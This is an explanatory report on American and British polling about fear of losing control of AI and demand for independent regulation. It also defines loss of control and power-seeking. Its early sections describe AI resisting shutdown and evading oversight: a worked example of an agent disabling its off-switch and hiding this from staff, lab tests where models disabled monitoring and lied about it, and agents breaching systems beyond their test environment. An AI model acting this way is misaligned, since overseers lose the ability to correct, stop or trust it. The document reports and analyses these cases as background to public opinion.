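# Public fear of losing control of AI and the demand for an independent regulator

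## What do "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "independent regulator" mean?

Fear of losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) moved from specialist circles into ordinary politics during 2025 and 2026. In the United States and Britain, most people polled in those years said they worried about it, and most wanted someone other than the AI companies to check very powerful systems. The dispute concerns a few firms, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and mainly their frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Many of these models now work as agents, which take a task, break it into steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, often with nobody watching each step.

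### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, so a system that beat humans only at mathematics would not qualify. The term is not always used this way. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about the technology, spoke to the Washington State broadcaster TVW of "superintelligent AI far smarter than all humans". The British Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that the bill defines it as "a system that could disempower state authorities".

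Sobel defines superintelligence by what a system could do to a government, and Scher defines it by how clever the system is, so a system could meet one definition but not the other. A specialised hacking system might be able to cripple a state while being useless at most other things, and a brilliant research assistant on an isolated computer might threaten nobody. A person who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal may be thinking of either kind of system, or of something from a film.

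Much of the worry about how superintelligence might arrive centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that deletes the wrong files does not meet that test, because its operators can stop it and restore a backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a similar threshold, "no clear path to regaining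 control", and describes two routes to it. People may gradually hand over decisions until nobody can practically take them back (passive loss of control), or a system may actively undermine the measures that restrain it.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use a lower threshold, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They also cite other researchers' severity scale, which rises from "deviation" to "bounded" and then "strict" loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great harm but people can interrupt it, while they cannot easily interrupt the strict kind.

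The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions that must coincide for a severe loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining control. It must also be inclined to use that capability, which could come from a person's instructions or from misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and what its developers or users intended. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result, while others think the necessary capabilities will never appear or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

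### Why some researchers expect AI to seek power

Power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its operators intended. The argument that capable systems would tend towards it does not assume malice. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a drug for some disease, and the agent ranks its plans only by the chance that each produces a working drug. The agent would succeed half the time if it ran to the end, but there is a one-in-five chance that the company switches it off first. Leaving the switch alone gives a 40% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5) and disabling it gives 50%, so the agent disables it. The same calculation favours plans that bring in more money and computers, since both raise the odds of finding the drug, and plans that hide all this from the staff, who would otherwise step in. The ranking would be much the same if the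 goal were a sales target or a mathematical proof. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Bengio's version, in The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, is that a system might work out that it can reach its goal only if it stays switched on, which would set it against anyone who tried to stop it.

The argument fails if the staff would notice the tampering and shut the agent down for it more than one time in five, because disabling the switch is then the worse plan. Good monitoring protects people as long as it catches the system often enough, but the people who worry most expect it to catch systems less often as they become more capable. The example also assumes that the agent cares about only one outcome and gives no weight to the staff's authority to stop it. An agent with a better goal would rank its plans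 differently.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award together with Bengio, rejects this line of thought. He dismissed the prospect of human extinction in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises his reasons. He argues that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not follow from intelligence. He expects future systems to pursue precise objectives inside structural guardrails. He also says that today's language models have no real understanding of the world, so a superintelligence built on them is an illusion.

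The point about evolution is the weakest of these, because the agent in the drug example needs no urge to dominate. It disables the switch for the same reason it orders more test tubes, which is that both help it complete its task. Guardrails are a better answer, since a rule against touching the switch would exclude that plan. People still disagree about whether engineers can write rules that hold against a system that is very good at finding gaps in them. LeCun's doubts about language models are relevant to when the problem might arise, but they don't settle whether a different kind of AI would have it.

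Experiments have not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. That instruction comes close to asking for the behaviour, so the result is hard to apply to ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. They assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. The two available studies of self-copying gave conflicting results, and none of the 19 studies scored high on realism.

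Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI training, so their restraint is notable. The review's main weakness is that it covers models only up to mid-2025, at least a generation behind those the public was hearing about by autumn 2026.

### Independent of whom?

An independent regulator is a public body that has legal powers over AI companies and is not controlled by them. In a stricter sense, it is also free of day-to-day control by politicians. For an international body, independence can also mean that no single country controls it. Existing bodies tend to have one kind of independence and lack another.

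American intelligence agencies are an example of evaluators outside the AI companies. According to TVW, developers let these agencies examine frontier models before release under an arrangement with the Trump administration. The agencies have no commercial stake in a launch, but they answer to the president and serve one country. Their independence from industry is also limited, because the arrangement is voluntary and developers could stop cooperating.

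METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, is not part of any government, and no politician decides what it publishes. But AI companies control what it gets to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company should give embedded evaluators such as METR "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic, which he runs, to doing so. That would let outside evaluators see much more, but as long as no law requires it, each company can choose whether to grant this access.

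The *International AI Safety Report 2026* belongs to no single country. Its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). However, governments nominate many of the panel's members, so it is hardly independent of politicians, and it has no authority over anyone.

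Several other terms in the debate concern legal authority, which is separate from independence. Under self-regulation, companies set and check their own safety rules, and no outside body can compel them. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety measures, with or without legal backing. Licensing goes furthest, because it requires a company to get official permission before it builds or releases a system. In the United States, preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, determines whether a state such as California may act on its own.

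A regulator can also lose its independence through regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026), LeCun worries about this more than about extinction, and fears rules that entrench the dominant companies and shut out smaller rivals.

### July to September 2026

The polls of autumn 2026 followed eight weeks of unusual news. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then checked their own testing and found breaches they had not known about.

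People who agreed that the episode was serious disagreed about what kind of event it was. LeCun maintained that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them, that the test environment was badly built and that such incidents are entirely preventable. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets "they were not asked to attack" and that were unrelated to their task. If Amodei is right, a more secure environment would have contained the agents without correcting their behaviour. Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own and that OpenAI afterwards deactivated the unreleased model involved. People had therefore regained control at modest cost, so the strict definition does not apply. The label fits much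 better under the looser standard of Uuk and colleagues, which is that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, although headlines could give that impression.

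On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon predicted systems that would "acquire real power and resources" and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. By 14 September, his posts had drawn more than 170 million views, according to The Straits Times.

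Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities, but no halt to training, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed starting with the embedded evaluators, then agreeing on common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

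President Donald Trump replied on 14 September in posts that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reproduces. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is also a position on independence, because it puts all control in one elected office.

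### What a poll measures

A poll estimates what share of a population would give a particular answer to a question when the pollster asked it. People surveyed in mid-September 2026 had just heard insiders predict catastrophe and a president deny it, so a rise in poll results since the spring may or may not last after the news coverage fades.

How the pollster finds people also affects the result. A probability sample is drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as home addresses, so that every person on it has a known chance of selection. This is slow and expensive, and many of the people selected never answer. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster weights their answers afterwards, counting some respondents more than others so that the group resembles the population in traits such as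 age, education and past vote. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. People who volunteer for online surveys may well feel differently about technology from people of the same age and education who don't, which could shift the result on a question about AI.

The margin of error measures how far a poll result is likely to differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points, so if pollsters repeated the draw many times, about 95 in every 100 samples would land within 3 points of the true figure. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. For a subgroup of 250, such as Republicans under 45, the margin doubles to about 6 points. A change between two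 polls of 1,000 has to exceed roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. Weighting increases all these numbers somewhat. The formula assumes a random draw, so the margin reported for an opt-in poll depends on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everyone else.

A poll's margin of error doesn't include the effect of how the question is worded. Many pollsters read out a statement, such as "An independent body should test powerful AI before release", and ask whether people agree. Some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, particularly on a subject they have rarely thought about. A forced choice makes them pick between stated alternatives, for example between outside testing that might delay useful products and quicker release with the companies doing their own checks. Support often drops when the question mentions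 a drawback like this. A forced choice also gives the pollster more influence, because the result depends on how fairly the alternatives describe each side. Questions about AI usually have to explain the subject as well, and a respondent who reads that superintelligence "could disempower state authorities" is answering a different question from one who reads that it would outperform people at mental work.

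Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Even a well-made question about worry doesn't measure it, since someone can tell a pollster that AI frightens them and then vote on rent and the price of petrol. Pollsters measure salience separately, by asking people to name the country's most important problem or to rank a list of issues.

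## How many people fear losing control of AI?

In a poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

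For a survey in May, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut had live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, which gives a probability sample (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the September poll used the same method, its margin of error was about 3.5 points, which is small compared with the 48-point gap between people who were concerned and those who were not.

Quinnipiac's release describes AI systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who puts the chance at one in fifty can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people are afraid.

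A Politico poll instead asked people to grade the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together and reported on 16 September, as Common Dreams quotes it, that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Without the people who chose "moderate", the share is 37%.

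That is almost exactly Quinnipiac's 38%, even though a different firm asked a different question using a different method. It therefore seems that a little under four in ten American adults strongly feared a catastrophe in September 2026. Fewer people expect one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the summer's incidents and warnings.

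### Questions about control itself

Extinction is a stronger claim than loss of control, since people could lose control of an AI system that never kills anybody. Fewer pollsters have asked directly about loss of control than about extinction.

In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system if somebody built it. This doesn't show how many people are afraid, because a voter who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could give the same answer without being worried. The subject is also new to most respondents. *Opinions on Advanced AI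 Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which covers the firm's survey of 2,000 adults a year earlier, describes the public's knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is close to a fear of active loss of control, although not every such act would meet the strict definitions.

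The highest percentages come from questions about what people want. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, run a joint polling centre called AP-NORC. In its poll released on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. AP-NORC's sampling is among the best in American polling. It draws respondents from AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC recruits from randomly selected home addresses. It then weights the answers by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote (AP-NORC, 2026).

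However, people can consider a goal extremely important without fearing that it won't be met. Most airline passengers, for example, think safety is extremely important but don't worry when they board. The respondents did distinguish between goals. Only about half rated promoting technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American research group that polls on AI regulation, got still higher figures in June. It put three statements to 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June and asked whether they agreed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

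- 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".
- 84% agreed and 7% disagreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it.
- 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

Only the statement about Congress mentions a risk, and its full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) combines that claim with a demand. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to be careful can't answer accurately, and will probably agree. The off switch is even easier to endorse because the statement mentions no downside and doesn't specify how the switch would work. The three items show that almost nobody objects to human control of AI, but they are much weaker evidence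 of how many people expect to lose it.

### Power-seeking is missing from the polls

No published poll appears to include a question on whether AI systems seek power, in those words. In a survey of 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) instead asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. In response, 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers.

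A reader survey by the news site California Insider came closest to asking about AI systems' own aims. Of those who replied, 76% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans did not specify, and 73% thought such systems would produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. Readers chose whether to take part, so the percentages can't be generalized to Californians or any other group. A system with an unintended objective would not necessarily seek power, although proponents of instrumental convergence argue that it often would.

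*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning and psychology. The team showed 403 Americans explanations of 16 concerns about AI and asked how concerned they were about each. The explanation of superintelligence included a short version of the power-seeking argument, in which the system's goal was to make money. The researchers therefore told participants what AI would do and measured their reaction.

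One survey gives some indication of whether people think AI can act on its own. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They asked whether generative AI systems, such as chatbots, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of those surveyed, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, about 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The survey took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the answers might well be different now.

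Polls measure how much people fear certain outcomes, but not what they think AI systems want. Someone can be very concerned about human survival because they expect a machine to turn on its makers, or because they expect a dictator to give an obedient machine a terrible order.

### Losing control beside other worries

A Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. The 73% who were concerned about survival therefore probably include many who mainly fear other people. Still, 33% choosing autonomous agents is a lot for an idea so new to ordinary politics.

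Concern about jobs rivals concern about losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as to want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes a question, published in July, that asked voters to choose between the two worries. They leaned towards economic disruption as the bigger one. The article gives no percentages for that question, which predates the September warnings.

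The Clearer Thinking study compared the widest range of concerns. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job losses, the concentration of power in a few hands, and autonomous weapons. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. These two roughly correspond to the passive and active routes to loss of control in the Singapore Consensus, and participants were more worried about the passive, gradual route.

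The ranking below the top three is uncertain, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and a repeat of the study could easily swap neighbouring items. The sample was also small and recruited through an online platform. Even so, people worried more about things AI is already doing, such as faking voices and flooding social media, than about superintelligence. Superintelligence still worried them, as every concern except AI suffering averaged at least 2, the "somewhat concerned" point.

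Other evidence fits the idea that gradually handing control to AI bothers people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that more than a quarter of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. People may oppose handing over such decisions without ever having thought about superintelligence.

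Some of the best surveys do not ask about control of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability panel, in two waves between February and July 2026, what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs, while 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. The list did not include human control of AI, so the survey does not show where it would rank.

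Few voters rank AI among their top political issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named it as one of their top two, and Jain calculates that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. A June 2026 Fox News poll found that concern about AI was rising but still far below concern about inflation, which worried 86% of voters extremely or very much, and healthcare, at 81%. Many Americans also see other threats as likely causes of extinction. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

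People may rank AI low because they don't mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, or because they mean it but see no way to act on it by voting. To find out which, a pollster would have to ask them why they left AI off their list.

### Party, age and sex

Fear of AI divides Americans by party less than most subjects do. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who answered "significant" or "moderate" raises the figures to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters, so the gap comes from people with milder fears. Democrats and Republicans were one to five points apart on AIPI's three control statements. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

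The partisan gap is wider on the speed of AI development. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, against only about half of Republicans. Trump had by then rejected calls for a slowdown, and Republicans who agree with him about China might fear AI but still not want to say it is developing too fast. Or partisans may have begun to follow their leaders on AI in general during the autumn. Only asking the same question repeatedly over several months could show which explanation is right.

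The polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. AIPI found that the share of voters more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth rose from 41% among those aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 or older.

AIPI's age groups contain roughly 200 to 400 people each, so chance alone might produce a difference of about 10 points between two of them, but not 32. Other surveys support AP-NORC's result. In the June–July wave of the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, against 30% of those 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, a share that fell with each older group to 44% among the over-65s. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which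 draws on a long-running survey with Bentley University, reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

AIPI's sample may explain part of the difference, since it covers only likely voters, and young people who vote are not typical of their age group. Opt-in recruitment is a weaker explanation, because the Wisconsin researchers also ran their survey over the web and got the opposite pattern. On balance, the evidence suggests that young people are now more negative about AI in general than older people. AIPI's poll is the main one that publishes results on control by age. Young voters in that poll were somewhat less insistent on control, with 74% of those aged 18 to 34 wanting the guaranteed off switch, against 86% of voters overall.

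Women worry more about AI than men do. AIPI found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, but the gap in the Wisconsin survey was smaller, 51% to 45%. In the Clearer Thinking study, being a woman was associated with an average concern about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale. Travis M. reports that a statistical model with twelve personal traits, including age, income, education and politics, accounted for only 8% of the differences in how much people worry about AI.

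### Has the fear grown?

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI repeatedly, which is necessary to measure change in opinion. The research site Our World in Data calls comparable opinion data over time rare. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Three American polling series go back to 2023 or earlier.

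Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has the longest series of polls. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults this question from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov, an online polling firm, has asked how concerned people are about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The YouGov figures below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

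| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | higher than in March |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | |

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure has stayed within two points since then. Gallup's figure fell by nine points and then recovered. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned in April 2023, and YouGov recorded 43% that November. The share had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had risen again since March 2025.

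Worry about AI jumped in 2023, then eased on two of the three measures before it rose again. Pew's and Gallup's latest figures are within a point of their 2023 levels, so they don't show a steady increase in fear. Other polling series show a moderate rise. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

Pew's most recent reading dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show how opinion changed over the summer. In September, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollster describes as little changed from March. The September headlines apparently did not change what people thought about AI in their own lives. They may still have raised fears about survival or control, but nobody seems to have asked the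 same question about either before and after the summer. YouGov's 36% from late 2024 and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show that fear has doubled, because YouGov asked about AI ending the human race and Quinnipiac about AI potentially threatening it, which is much easier to agree with.

### AI researchers and the public

People who work on AI are more positive about it than the public, but many of them also fear catastrophe. Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 47% were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited. Pew's figures for the general public in August 2024 were 11% and 51%.

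The largest survey of researchers about extreme risks is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably choose "significant risk" in Politico's poll or tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Researchers and the public are therefore closer in their views on catastrophe than the figures on excitement suggest, but researchers also expect large benefits.

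Both expert surveys are old for this field, and their respondents had not seen the agents of 2026. At least 1,200 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, which suggests that worry inside the companies is common. But the signers chose to take part, as do readers who answer a website's questionnaire, so neither group is a representative sample.

There is little evidence that people fear AI out of ignorance, or that those who know more about it fear it less. In a late 2024 YouGov poll, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Clearer Thinking found no link between self-reported knowledge and concern, although only 10 of its 403 participants called themselves experts. In the Wisconsin survey, 48% of people with a college degree called AI very or extremely risky for society, as did 48%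 of people with a high-school education or less. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from many earlier surveys that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, and can also be more concerned about particular risks.

### Outside the United States

British polls show considerable unease about AI but seldom ask about losing control of it. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK from 16 to 22 April. It found that 41% agreed they were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. The statement about fear didn't specify what people might be afraid of. YouGov tried interviews in which UK residents described their worries in their own words. One man in north-west England foresaw "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society", others raised fraud, deepfakes and abuse,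 and all of these worries were about what people do with AI.

YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years which threats Britons thought most likely to end humanity. The share naming AI rose by 10 points in 2023, as senior figures in the field were warning publicly about extinction. Pew's American series also jumped that year.

Americans seem to be more worried about AI than people in many other countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) write in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked its question. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They also warn that nearly all the research they reviewed comes from North America and Europe, and that the Global South is badly underrepresented. These comparisons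 cover general feelings about AI, so they can't show whether people in China and India are less afraid of losing control of it or just more hopeful about what it will bring.

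## Do people want an independent regulator, and whom would they trust?

People who worry about AI may want different things done about it. Existing police and courts could enforce a law against selling AI that helps people build biological weapons. A contract could let outside auditors test a model before release. An independent regulator is a bigger step than either, because it is a standing public body with its own staff and legal powers. Headline writers often treat support for one of these as support for all three.

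### Rules of some kind

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of American adults thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. Another 7% thought it was not important. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a company's voluntary code to a licensing system. Even Trump, who opposes strong regulation, has written about the guardrail that AI needs.

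A somewhat lower share of Americans, 65%, think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. That includes majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. People can answer this way without having a particular law in mind, so the question measures dissatisfaction more than support for a policy.

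Support remains high when the question mentions a drawback. Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition between the United States and China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. The question referred to "maintaining" rules, so some respondents may have assumed that adequate ones already existed.

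The AI Policy Institute offered likely voters pairs of policies in June 2026 and asked them to choose one from each pair.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
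| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch approach | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

Voters preferred standards to a ban, but they preferred a ban to no regulation. The ban would have lasted until research proved the more powerful systems safe. AIPI interprets the 63% support for the ban as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, since support fell to 21% when voters could choose standards instead.

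British evidence points the same way, although the best-known figure is about comfort with AI rather than support for laws. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a study with the Alan Turing Institute, researchers asked UK residents which of a list of measures would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations came first, with 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which carried out the fieldwork, summarises the result in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* as 72% supporting laws on AI. However, someone could feel reassured by a law and still think it too expensive to support.

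Political views make little difference to that answer. The National Centre for Social Research's *British Social Attitudes* (2025) analyses the same survey and shows that laws would reassure 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right. Income and digital skills matter more. The odds of choosing laws were about 1.7 times as high for people with a household income above £1,500 a month as for people below it, holding politics, age, ethnicity and education constant. Basic digital skills made about as much difference.

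### Checks by someone other than the companies

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

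Support for outside standards extends well beyond the people who distrust the companies. About 24% of respondents had at least some trust in the companies' leaders, and even if all the opponents of independent standards came from that group, most of the group would still not be opposed. People can think a company is honest and still want someone else to check its work, as they do with its financial accounts.

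The words "even if it slows down AI development" make the question look tougher than it is, because about three-quarters of respondents already wanted slower development. In the same poll, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A question about higher prices or delayed medical treatments would have been a harder test of their support for standards.

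Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify who would write the standards or check compliance. An industry association could write them and each company could certify its own products, which many supporters might not consider independent. AIPI's questions specify that the government would lead on standards or review the models. Among Democrats, 67% favoured government-led standards, compared with 61% of Republicans. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

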